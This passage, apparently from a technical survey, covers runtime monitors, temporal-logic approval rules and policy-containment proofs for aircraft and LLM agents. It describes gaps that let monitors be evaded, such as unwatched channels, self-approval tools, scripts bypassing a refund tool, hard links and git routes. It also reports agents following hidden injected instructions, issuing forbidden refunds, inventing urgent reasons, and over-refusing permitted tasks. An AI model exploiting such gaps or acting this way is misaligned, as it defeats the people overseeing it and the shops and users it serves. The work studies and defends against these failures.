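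The override protects against errors by the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues mention the danger that a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system's self-checks should prevent that, and the pilot can step in if they don't. A designer has to judge whether the person or the monitor is more likely to be wrong when they disagree. The 1.5-second limit is a reason to trust the monitor, because an alert pilot who can see the ground will rarely let the aircraft get that close.

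If the primary controller is software, the case for letting it override the monitor is much weaker, because the safety proof holds for any primary controller only if no primary controller can override the monitor.

### When several monitors disagree

ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, allows a drone to have several backup controllers. One might steer it away from other aircraft, another away from the ground and a third away from no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. A design that deals with the most critical danger first would avoid the ground and might then leave the permitted area. The drone could therefore break a rule even if each monitor has been proven to keep its own rule when acting alone.

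An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but they need an order of priority, which is a rule about decision authority among machines. F3269 was originally built around Simplex, and its second version also allows for filters.

### What a monitor can enforce

Monitors that can only stop a program don't conflict in this way. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Several of these monitors running together enforce all their rules, because stopping a program early never breaks a rule that such a monitor can enforce.

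Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on what they can observe:

- A monitor sees a single run, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on what else could have happened. This excludes AG EF human.
- It can't see the future, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will put it right later.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so the violation must show in a finite trace.

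The formula G (request → F answer) requires a human to answer every request eventually. This is a liveness property, so the monitor never detects a violation that would justify stopping the program.

Adding a ten-second deadline turns the formula into a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop the program still can't enforce it. Schneider points out that stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. The deadline still passes without an answer. If the deadline is ten program steps instead, the monitor can satisfy the formula by stopping the program at the ninth step, though the human still hasn't answered. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory to handle timing rules by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

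A useful rule therefore needs a default action that the monitor can carry out itself. In the earlier formula, G (request → (F[0,10] answer ∨ F[10,12] stop)), that action is the stop. The monitor can't make the human answer, but it can trigger the stop, so it can keep the formula true whatever the human does. For a request to do something risky, the default can be to refuse. Monitors can't freeze the motion of a car or an F-16 any more than they can freeze the clock, so they have to act while a recovery is still possible.

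*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses **edit automata**, monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions and insert others. A Simplex monitor does something similar when it replaces the primary controller's command with the backup's.

Edit automata can enforce every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while making it seem to the program that they have happened, then releases everything when the program performs the audit. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect outside the monitor, which satisfies the rule because a program that does nothing needs no audit.

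A monitor can't hold back a request to a human until the answer arrives, because the human would never see the request. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same limitation for email, where a monitor can't simulate sending a message and then wait for a reply. The monitor could insert its own answer, but that would be a forgery. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have, so a designer could rule out forged answers by requiring the human's digital signature.

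Overlapping requests are also a problem. If a new request always arrives before the human has answered the previous one, there is never a moment when every request has been answered. A monitor that waits for such a moment would hold everything back forever, even if the human answers each request in turn.

The rule that every action needs prior approval, G (act → approved), avoids these difficulties. It is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking any unapproved action.

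### Checking a rule step by step

Rules about the past suit monitors because the monitor can decide at once whether a step is allowed. Past-time temporal logic has operators that mirror "next" and "until":

- Y p: p held at the previous step.
- p S q ("p since q"): q held at some step up to now, and p has held at every step after it.

Suppose that a software copilot may switch sensors only if the pilot has approved, and that each approval covers one switch. The formula is:

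G (switch → Y ((¬refused ∧ ¬switch) S approved))

It allows a switch only if, as of the previous step, the pilot had given an approval and no refusal or switch had followed it.

The monitor can check this without storing the trace. The formula p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true one step ago. The monitor can therefore keep a single bit that records whether there is an unused approval, and update it after each step.

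| Attempted event | Bit before | Decision | Bit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot tries to switch | 0 | Block | 0 |
| The pilot approves | 0 | | 1 |
| The copilot tries to switch | 1 | Allow | 0 |
| The copilot tries to switch again | 0 | Block | 0 |
| The pilot approves | 0 | | 1 |
| The pilot changes their mind and refuses | 1 | | 0 |
| The copilot tries to switch | 0 | Block | 0 |

For a longer formula, the monitor stores at most one bit for each temporal operator and updates the innermost parts first. The memory and the work at each step depend on the length of the formula, not on how long the system has been running.

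The designer may have overlooked the case where an approval and a refusal arrive in the same step. The update rule then sets the bit to 1, so the approval takes precedence. To give the refusal precedence, the designer can replace "approved" with "approved ∧ ¬refused".

To enforce a deadline, a monitor needs a clock reading as well as bits. For the ten-second rule, it can store the time of the oldest unanswered request and carry out the default action when ten seconds have passed. If each approval applies to one particular action, the monitor has to store every open approval, and their number may have no fixed limit. Schneider accepts that some safety properties need unlimited memory, but expects real security rules to need only a modest amount.

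Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The bit is reliable only if these assumptions hold. If the copilot has a second way of switching sensors that the monitor doesn't watch, it can switch without approval while the bit stays at 0. If the copilot can write to the monitor's memory, it can set the bit to 1 and approve its own request.

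## Enforcing approval and escalation rules on LLM agents

A large language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of **tools**, such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund", and wraps it in a program that reads its output. When the model writes a tool's name and arguments in the agreed format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A refund happens only when the program runs the refund tool, not when the model writes "I have refunded the customer". A monitor between the model's output and the tools can therefore stop a refund whatever the model has written.

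The developer could put the rule in the model's instructions instead, but models don't always follow instructions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a PayPal refund, and the model tried to issue it.

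*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compared the options using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains. A written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others.

| How the developer applies the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
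| Not at all | 91% | 32% | None |
| In the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| A monitor checks each call against formulas | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With the procedure in its prompt, the model refused too many permitted tasks. It completed only 18% of them when the procedure had ten or more constraints. A smaller model, Flash-Lite, blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks with the procedure in its prompt, but 98% with the monitor. The monitor's formulas came from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so it should block nearly all forbidden tasks. The more useful result is that it barely interfered with permitted ones.

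### From a written call to a verdict

Suppose a shop's agent writes a call that would refund $800 in case 17. Four things happen before the refund tool can run:

1. The program adds the call and its arguments to the trace.
2. The monitor works out which of the formula's symbols are true at this step. This is **grounding**, the mapping from real events to symbols. The tool's name makes "refund" true, and comparing the amount with a limit of $500 makes "large" true.
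3. The monitor checks the formula against the trace, including the new call.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, asks a human, or makes the model write a different one.

If the monitor blocks a call, it must also remove the call from the trace, as Xiao and colleagues' monitor does. Suppose a supervisor has approved the refund, but a separate rule blocks the call because the agent chose the wrong payment method. If the blocked call still counted as a refund, it would use up the approval, and the corrected call would fail too.

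An allowed call can also go wrong. If the payment service times out, the money may or may not have moved, so it is safer to treat the approval as used until someone confirms what happened. If the agent sends two refund calls at the same moment, the monitor has to finish processing one before it checks the other, or it could allow both on the same approval.

### One approval, two refunds

The shop wants a supervisor to approve every refund. Writing O p for "p held at some earlier step", the obvious formula is:

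G (refund → O approved)

An approval never runs out under this formula. The copilot's single-use rule for switching sensors works better here:

G (refund → Y (¬refund S approved))

This says that a supervisor has approved and that no refund has happened since the approval.

| Event in case 17 | "Approved at some earlier point" | "No refund since the approval" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to refund $800 | Block | Block |
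| The supervisor approves $800 | | |
| The agent refunds $800 | Allow | Allow |
| The agent tries to refund another $800 | Allow | Block |

The first formula is an easy mistake because it sounds like "approval before refund". In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, the predicate Before requires only that a matching call happened at least once. Xiao and colleagues' example refund rule has the same weakness. It forbids refunds before an approval and caps each refund at $42, but after one approval the agent can send any number of $42 refunds. Their language can count calls, so a designer could limit the number of refunds per approval.

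The second formula has a different gap. If the supervisor approves $40 in case 17, the agent can use that approval to refund $800 in case 52, because "approved" records only that someone approved something. The approval has to name the case and the amount. For every case *c* and amount *a*, the rule becomes:

G (refund(c, a) → Y (¬refund(c) S approved(c, a)))

Here refund(c) means a refund of any amount in case *c*. Suppose the supervisor approves $800 and then changes it to $500. If the formula had ¬refund(c, a) in the middle, these would count as two separate approvals, and the agent could pay out $1,300. As written, the formula allows only one payment, though the agent can still choose the larger amount. To prevent that, the designer has to let a newer approval cancel an older one in the same case.

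The monitor in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) caught 95.8% of rule-breaking runs when it could read the arguments of each call, and 63.9% when it couldn't. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in SOP-Bench (a different benchmark from SOPBench), which accepts some incorrect runs because its evaluator never reads the arguments.

### Escalation with a deadline and a default

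Now suppose the agent may refund up to $500 on its own and must escalate anything larger to the supervisor. The agent could avoid the rule by splitting $800 into two refunds of $400, so the limit has to apply to the running total for the case. Xiao and colleagues' monitor keeps counters for such quantities, but only within a single session. If the customer can start a new conversation, the total has to come from the shop's database. Agent-C allows for this with read-only queries that rules can use, for example to check whether a payment method matches the one on the order.

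If the supervisor has ten minutes to answer, the rule in seconds is:

G (escalate → (F[0,600] answer ∨ F[600,605] refuse))

As in the earlier deadline rules, a "no" counts as an answer. If no answer comes, the monitor carries out the default, which is to refuse the refund. If the default were to pay, the refund would go through unless someone refused it, and the approval rule would become a veto rule.

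The supervisor might also click "approve" in the eleventh minute, after the agent has refused the customer's request. The refund formula would treat that as a new approval. To prevent this, the monitor should accept an approval only while the request is open.

VIGIL has a rule for bounded responses, but it measures the limit in events instead of seconds. An agent waiting for a supervisor may produce no events, in which case the deadline never arrives.

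Some duties, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, have no obvious deadline. G (refund → F confirm) would be a liveness property on an endless run, but an agent's session ends. Xiao and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the end of the session. At the end of the session, their monitor reminds the agent of unfinished duties and records a failure if any remain, but it can't make the model send the confirmation.

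### What a monitor at the boundary guarantees

If every refund has to go through the monitored tool, and the monitor correctly matches the symbols in the rules to what they stand for, the recorded events obey the safety rules in every run. As with other run-time assurance, this is true regardless of how the model chooses its calls, even if it is following an attacker's instructions hidden in an email.

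Schneider's conditions for monitors still apply, including that the agent can't tamper with the monitor's records, such as approvals. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, the agent had a tool called action_confirmed that recorded the user's approval in the trace. That is good enough for a benchmark, but a deployed agent with such a tool could approve its own refunds, so the approval should come through a channel that only the supervisor can use.

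The guarantee does not cover the model's intentions, since a careful agent and one looking for a way to defraud the shop can leave identical traces. It also does not cover the quality of the agent's choices. A supervisor who relies on the agent's misleading summary of a case can approve a refund to a customer who was owed nothing, and that refund still satisfies the formula. An agent that never issues refunds also satisfies the approval rule.

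### Rules with triggers

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. One example rule triggers before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the sender's family. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model examine its own plan. The rule for asking defines what happens when the user permits or stops the action, but not what happens if the user never answers.

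AgentSpec has no temporal operators. Its conditions are ordinary Python functions, so a developer could write one that searches the history for an unused approval. The rule would then depend on that function being correct.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 25 kinds of risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, which is consistent with these counts if we exclude two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the flaw it had been told to write. The researchers acted as the human inspectors, who would have to read all 333 flagged programs in a real deployment, and let 58 through as harmless, including all 24 in one category.

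### Checking during generation

Agent-C checks a tool call before the model has finished its turn. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, the model has to try again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the call back to the start of the tool's name and generate a new one. Providers of closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts those models again from the beginning. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message for the model to read.

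Kamath and colleagues prove that a trace that complies with the rules still complies after adding any tool call Agent-C returns. For complete sessions, the theorem covers only those that end normally. It excludes sessions in which the model stops while a duty is outstanding, because Agent-C ends those with an error.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, where an LLM plays customers of a shop or an airline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of airline sessions that followed the rules from 70% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 42% to 43.5%. In 17 further shop tasks where the customer wanted something forbidden, the model took the harmful action 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

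The 100% follows from the theorem, provided that the formulas capture the policy. The effect on completed tasks is less predictable and was larger for weaker models. Deleting and regenerating part of a call worked better than prompting again. With Qwen3-8B as the shop's agent, 42.1% of tasks were completed with regeneration, compared with 36.5% with prompting again, and regeneration used 40% fewer output tokens.

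### Judging the whole trace

VIGIL is designed for skills, packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do and often come with written rules. An LLM translates the rules into formulas, and a solver makes every decision after that. For each rule, the solver checks whether the facts in the trace contradict what the rule requires. If they do, it returns a smallest set of conditions that can't all be true, which identifies the call that broke the rule.

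One of VIGIL's rule forms can express most of the single-use rule by forbidding another refund after the first until there is an approval. But a variable such as the case number can link only two events, and this rule involves three, so an approval in case 52 could allow a second refund in case 17. Adding a rule that each refund needs an earlier approval in the same case wouldn't help, because the first approval in case 17 would satisfy it for both refunds.

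Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on recorded runs, so their results show how well it detects violations but not whether an agent could still finish its work. It missed 3 of 72 violations and flagged 8 of 80 harmless runs. In one miss, the agent ran a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check, but the trace showed only that the agent had run the script. One false alarm occurred because the LLM left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

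VIGIL is also ambiguous about missing approvals. Its policies can refer only to actions that occur in the run. The paper's definition counts an approval that never occurred as false, so the monitor would block the refund. But the implementation reports a rule as unsupported if it can't match the rule to the run. If it treated the approval rule this way, it would drop the rule exactly when the approval was missing.

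Xiao and colleagues write their rules as contracts, like those for the software copilot and its pilot. The assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds only within the authorised limit. In a contract, a failed assumption releases the agent from its guarantee, so an attacker who corrupted the policy service could free the agent from its limit. To prevent this, the monitor also blocks when an assumption has permanently failed.

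The system checks contracts for conflicts before using them. For example, two contracts conflict if one requires the agent's next action after a refund to be an email and the other requires it to be a log entry.

The same contracts can also be used to score finished runs. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that scores only the outcome, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never completed a task four times without breaking at least one rule. That result depends heavily on one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Between 97% and 99% of the model's successful runs broke it.

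*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (FAccT 2026) also combines these uses. It adapts monitoring techniques from safety-critical systems so that developers and outside auditors can test an AI product before release, check its logs afterwards, and intervene when they predict a violation.

Rules about tool calls can't stop an attack that needs no tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs of 22 models in which an attacker had hidden instructions in emails and other tool outputs. Their contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks the contracts missed, the model made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to change what the agent wrote in its reply.

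### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent whose tool call is blocked may keep retrying it. MENTOR, a system built by Anand and colleagues, therefore not only blocks calls but also recommends one that would make progress. LLMs first translate a company's written manual into temporal formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. As in controller synthesis, an algorithm then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its surroundings. For each point in the game, the algorithm works out which tools are unsafe and which bring the task closer to completion.

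In one example, an agent has to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago, and the manual requires a distance check before any booking. When the agent tries to book a train without one, MENTOR blocks the call and returns the rule with a suggestion to check the distance. If the agent tries to finish without booking anything, MENTOR blocks that too, up to a preset number of calls. A refund agent under such a system would be told to ask for approval of the $800 in case 17, and it couldn't satisfy the rules by doing nothing.

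Anand and colleagues saw unprotected agents invent an urgent reason to book business class. In MENTOR, the reason has to come from the user's original request. A separate LLM turns that request into structured facts before the agent's first call, so the agent's own claim of urgency doesn't count. That LLM can still misread the request.

MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's output. With open-weight models, it can also change the model's next-token probabilities so that the model can't write the name of an unsafe tool and is more likely to write the name of a useful one. On the benchmark's banking tasks, text advice raised Llama 3.1's score from 0% to 76%, while changing the probabilities raised it to 43%. But on a different benchmark, MANTRA, Llama sometimes failed to act on the text, and changing the probabilities worked better.

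Each score is the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all five runs, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only about 59%. On MANTRA's shop tasks, Gemma 4 scored 16% without protection, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR's text advice. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gains across MANTRA's four domains ranged from 3 to 14 percentage points. Each score had a standard error of 6 to 8 points, so some of these gains may be noise.

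### When one command hides many actions

A refund agent that can run Python scripts could bypass the refund tool by writing a script that contacts the payment service directly. A monitor of tool calls would detect only "run script". Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Tether* by checking what a command does instead of its text.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back anything the command tries to send over the network. From these records it infers a sequence of simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the network traffic. Otherwise it discards both the changes and the traffic.

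Tether also keeps a sensitivity label for every file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy made the report confidential. The rule works no matter how many files the agent copies the data through.

Tether's policy engine is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that a permissive rule can't override a denial from another rule in the same policy, and that a denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests, for runs of any length. For example, an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can no longer obtain administrator rights. An LLM wrote the proofs, and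 Lean checks every step.

The proofs start from the inferred actions, so they depend on Tether inferring them correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference with randomly generated commands and with an LLM that tried to get past the monitor. The LLM succeeded in 40% of attempts against the first version and in none against the third. The first version failed partly because it didn't track hard links, which give one file several names.

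On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 attacks that it could model. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which an LLM reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of them. The 344 exclude attacks that use databases or background processes, which Tether can only block entirely, and attacks such as putting malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

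Tether blocked 74 harmless runs, or 4.7% of the total harmless runs. In 17 of the 74, the agent had searched the whole disk for some text, which opened secret files. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the contents of those files, so it treats them as used. It can only allow or deny, though Sistla and colleagues suggest adding the option to ask a human.

### Comparing the results

| System | Test | Violations | Task success | Added time |
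|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec | Household robot tasks | Hazardous tasks completed fell from as many as 79% in a category to 0% | Safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Milliseconds |
| Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C | τ-bench shop tasks, Qwen3-32B | Sessions that broke a rule fell from 62.3% to 0% | Rose from 25.5% to 53.3% | 147 s on a 333 s task, averaged over shop and airline |
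| Li and colleagues' VIGIL | 152 recorded runs | Missed 4.2% of violations | Not measured; flagged 10% of harmless runs | 4.38 s per run, of which the solver took 0.27 s |
| Xiao and colleagues' contracts | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forbidden tasks not blocked fell from 68% to 2% | Fell from 91% to 90% | 0.135 s per task |
| Anand and colleagues' MENTOR | MANTRA airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | Not reported separately | Correct in all five runs rose from 34% to 61% | Described as negligible |
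| Sistla and colleagues' Tether | Two coding benchmarks | Missed none of 344 attacks that it can model | Not measured; blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | No figure given, but the tracing tool slowed the experiments |

The six systems can't be ranked from these figures, because the tests use different tasks, models and definitions of a violation. AgentSpec is the only one that several of the other groups tested alongside their own. It did worse in most of those comparisons, but on τ-bench's airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 38.7% within the rules with AgentSpec and 35.8% with Agent-C. The groups that ran these comparisons also supplied the rules for AgentSpec, and someone with more experience of its language might have written better ones.

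## Proving what an agent may do and what it may delegate

A monitor checks each tool call as the agent makes it. An engineer can also check the policy before the agent acts, by working out what it permits across all possible requests. This is most useful when a policy changes. Many coding agents run in a **sandbox**, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network, and ask for more access when they reach a limit. Someone then has to check whether the proposed policy allows anything the current one forbids, which is easy to miss in a long list of rules.

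An **SMT solver** can answer this question. It looks for numbers, text and other values that make a formula true, and it either finds some, proves that none exist or gives up. If old(r) means that the current policy allows request r, and new(r) means that the proposed one does, the solver has to find a request for which this formula is true:

new(r) ∧ ¬old(r)

Any request the analysis finds that the new policy allows and the old one denies is a concrete example of added access, much like a model checker's counterexample. If the analysis proves that no such request exists, the old policy **contains** the new one.

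### A containment query by hand

Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $500, and only to the original payment method. A proposed policy lowers the limit to $300 but leaves out the payment method:

- old: amount ≤ 500 ∧ method = original
- new: amount ≤ 300

The query is amount ≤ 300 ∧ ¬(amount ≤ 500 ∧ method = original). One can solve it in three steps:

1. The second half means that the amount is above $500 or the method isn't the original one.
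2. An amount above $500 contradicts the new limit of $300.
3. Nothing in the new policy rules out a different payment method, so a $100 refund to a PayPal account makes the formula true.

The policy with the lower limit therefore adds access. If the engineer restores the payment condition, both alternatives in step 1 lead to a contradiction, so no refund of any amount can satisfy the formula. Testing sample refunds couldn't establish this for every amount.

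Policy changes are harder to judge by eye when the policy includes "forbid" rules. Some policies allow a call only if an "allow" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so deleting a "forbid" rule can widen access.

### From cloud permissions to agent sandboxes

NVIDIA's policy prover applies this method to OpenShell, its sandbox for AI agents. Watson traces the idea to earlier work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on proving properties of the policies that control its servers, storage and user permissions. One AWS tool, CheckNoNewAccess, runs a containment query. DevToCash's *Build an IAM Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a narrower policy for an account based on the permissions it has used, then runs CheckNoNewAccess to prove that the draft adds no permissions. The proof doesn't show that the draft keeps every permission the account needs. Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight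 uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes Greenlight, a newer AWS service that uses automated reasoning to block agents' tool calls that violate a company's policies.

An OpenShell network rule restricts which program may contact which address, and sometimes what it may do there. In an example from NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, GitHub's command-line program, gh, may update files in one project's documentation folder. As a formula, the rule is:

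program = gh ∧ host = api.github.com ∧ port = 443 ∧ method = PUT ∧ path starts with /repos/NVIDIA/OpenShell/contents/docs/

The formulas for all the "allow" rules, joined with "or", describe every request the rules permit. Engineers can then write more formulas to ask other questions about the same policy. In *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, the OpenShell developer zredlined (2026) proposed asking whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write somewhere its owner meant to be read-only.

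A policy can fail to make an agent read-only even when each rule works as intended. Suppose it allows only read requests to GitHub's web interface, but also lets the program git connect to github.com. Git uses its own protocol, which the rules for web requests don't cover, so if the agent's GitHub credentials allow writing, it can use git to change the code. To find this route, the prover needs facts about what git can do over such a connection and what the credentials allow. If those facts are missing or wrong, it can produce a proof that the agent is read-only when it isn't.

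OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives decidable policy comparison as one reason, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether one policy contains another. Another reason is that Cedar offers a path to temporal policies, which could include rules about the order of actions.

### Which changes need a human

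**Privilege escalation** is a gain in permissions that nobody with the authority to grant it has approved. It is nearly the opposite of an agent escalating a decision to its supervisor. Containment queries can support a simple rule for preventing privilege escalation. Changes that narrow access can take effect automatically, but changes that widen it need a human's approval. If the solver stops without an answer, the safe choice is to treat the change as widening access.

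Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system around this rule. An LLM reads the user's task and writes a policy listing the tool calls that the task needs. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more, and a solver sorts each change into a narrowing or an expansion. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

| What the agent has read | Proposed change | Verdict |
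|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Also allow reading emails and sending Slack messages | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Narrowing |
| An email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | Allow sending email, if the instruction fools the LLM | Expansion |

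Between approvals, a policy change can remove permitted calls but cannot add any. Shi and colleagues call this **monotonic confinement**. It holds even if an attacker controls every change that the LLM proposes.

The paper's formal definition and algorithm treat any newly permitted call as an expansion, so a policy that swaps permission to read email for permission to send it requires approval. The overview describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of permitted calls, and under that description the same swap could pass without approval.

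Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. It reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents still performed their ordinary tasks about as well. But in these tests the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's verdict made no difference and the figures measure how well the LLM wrote policies. The LLM's initial policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

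*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that malicious tool results could lead an earlier version of Progent to relax its own rules. The solver now prevents this from happening silently. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so the approver's workload is low. But the approver still has to tell a legitimate expansion from a malicious one, and the table shows that Alice's request and the attacker's both arrive by email.

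Progent also lets a company, a developer and a user each add a fixed policy, in order of priority. A lower policy applies only to calls for which no higher policy has a rule, so it can't permit a call that a higher one explicitly forbids. But it can permit a call that the higher policy would block only by default. For example, a company policy with rules only for email would block refunds if used alone, but a lower policy can allow them. Shi and colleagues' statement that the combined policy permits nothing beyond what the higher one permits therefore doesn't follow from their definitions.

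When the OpenShell sandbox blocks a request, the agent can draft a rule that would allow it and submit the draft to a developer outside the sandbox. NVIDIA tells developers to judge the rule itself and treats the agent's explanation as supporting context. A developer can reject a draft with a comment such as "Scope this to docs/ paths only", and the agent can try again.

In May 2026, zredlined (2026) added the prover to this loop. If the prover finds no new problem with the changed policy, the draft passes in about a second. Otherwise the draft waits for a reviewer, who also gets the prover's evidence. Every such draft widens access, since it permits a request that the sandbox has just blocked. A strict containment test would therefore send all of them to a human. The prover lets some through, so the protection depends on whether its list of problems is complete. Alternatively, a human could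 set an outer boundary in advance and let any change inside it pass. This is still a containment query, but it compares the proposed policy with the boundary instead of the current policy.

The approver need not be human either. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the coding agent Codex in which a separate reviewer agent, instead of a person, reviews eligible requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The property G (act → approved) can still be true of such a system, but "approved" then means another model agreed.

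### "Says" and "speaks for"

An agent that starts subagents can pass on the access it has, so its policy also needs to limit what it may delegate. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), developed a logic for a similar problem, in which one computer makes a request on behalf of another computer or a person. A **principal** is any party that can make a request. The logic has two main operators:

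- **A says s** means that principal A asserts or requests s.
- **A speaks for B** means that whenever A says s, the system may conclude that B says s.

The relation "B controls s" connects requests to permissions. It means that if B says s, then s takes effect. For example, a manager might control refunds of up to $500, with an agent that speaks for the manager and a subagent that speaks for the agent.

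1. The subagent says "refund $400".
2. The subagent speaks for the agent, so the agent says "refund $400".
3. The agent speaks for the manager, so the manager says "refund $400".
4. The manager controls refunds of that size, so the shop pays.

If the subagent asks for $800, the first three steps still work, and they show that the manager says "refund $800". But the manager doesn't control a refund of that size, so the shop doesn't pay. Adding more subagents only adds steps like 2 and 3. However long the chain is, the request succeeds only if the chain's first member had the authority to make it.

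If a chain of delegation could end with more authority than it started with, the original limit would be pointless. A manager who may not approve an $800 refund could get one by asking an agent to arrange it.

The derivation depends on who can create a "speaks for" link. If an agent could declare that it speaks for the chief executive, it would gain the chief executive's authority. The usual rule is that only B, or someone who already speaks for B, can make A speak for B.

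This rule closes part of the loophole in the earlier formula against self-granted authority. The loophole lets a machine raise a helper's authority and the helper then raise the machine's. Under this rule, the machine can give the helper only authority that the machine already has, so a helper with none of its own can give back only what it received.

The loophole remains if the helper has its own authority. An agent that can only read orders might ask a payments agent for a refund, and the payments agent might pay on its own authority. Security engineers call this the **confused deputy** problem. One remedy is for the payments agent to include the request's origin in its message, as in "the payments agent says that the reading agent says 'refund $400'". The shop can then require both agents to have permission. The chain has only the permissions that all its members share, which can't exceed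 those of the first member.

A plain "speaks for" link also transfers too much authority, because the agent can then do anything the manager can. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, allows a principal to adopt a role, so the manager could delegate only the role of refund clerk, which has fewer permissions.

Hidden instructions are harder to handle in this logic. If an agent reads an attacker's email and then says "forward the inbox", it follows in the logic that the user says so too, because the agent speaks for the user. The attacker and the user are separate principals, but the LLM receives both their messages as text, and its request doesn't show whose message prompted it. Delegating less authority to the agent limits the damage but doesn't solve this problem.

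### Subgoals and combinations of permitted actions

An agent can go beyond its task by changing its plan, without gaining any new permissions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to diagnose a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review and send users' traffic to the selected version, but it must not send users to a version that is still unreviewed.

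| Plan | Check of each action alone | Check of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Select the version, record a review, send traffic | Allow | Allow |
| Select the version, send traffic | Allow | Deny |

The last action is the same in both plans, so a fixed list of permitted actions must either allow it in both or block it in both. A containment query about single calls can't distinguish the plans either, since both use only permitted calls.

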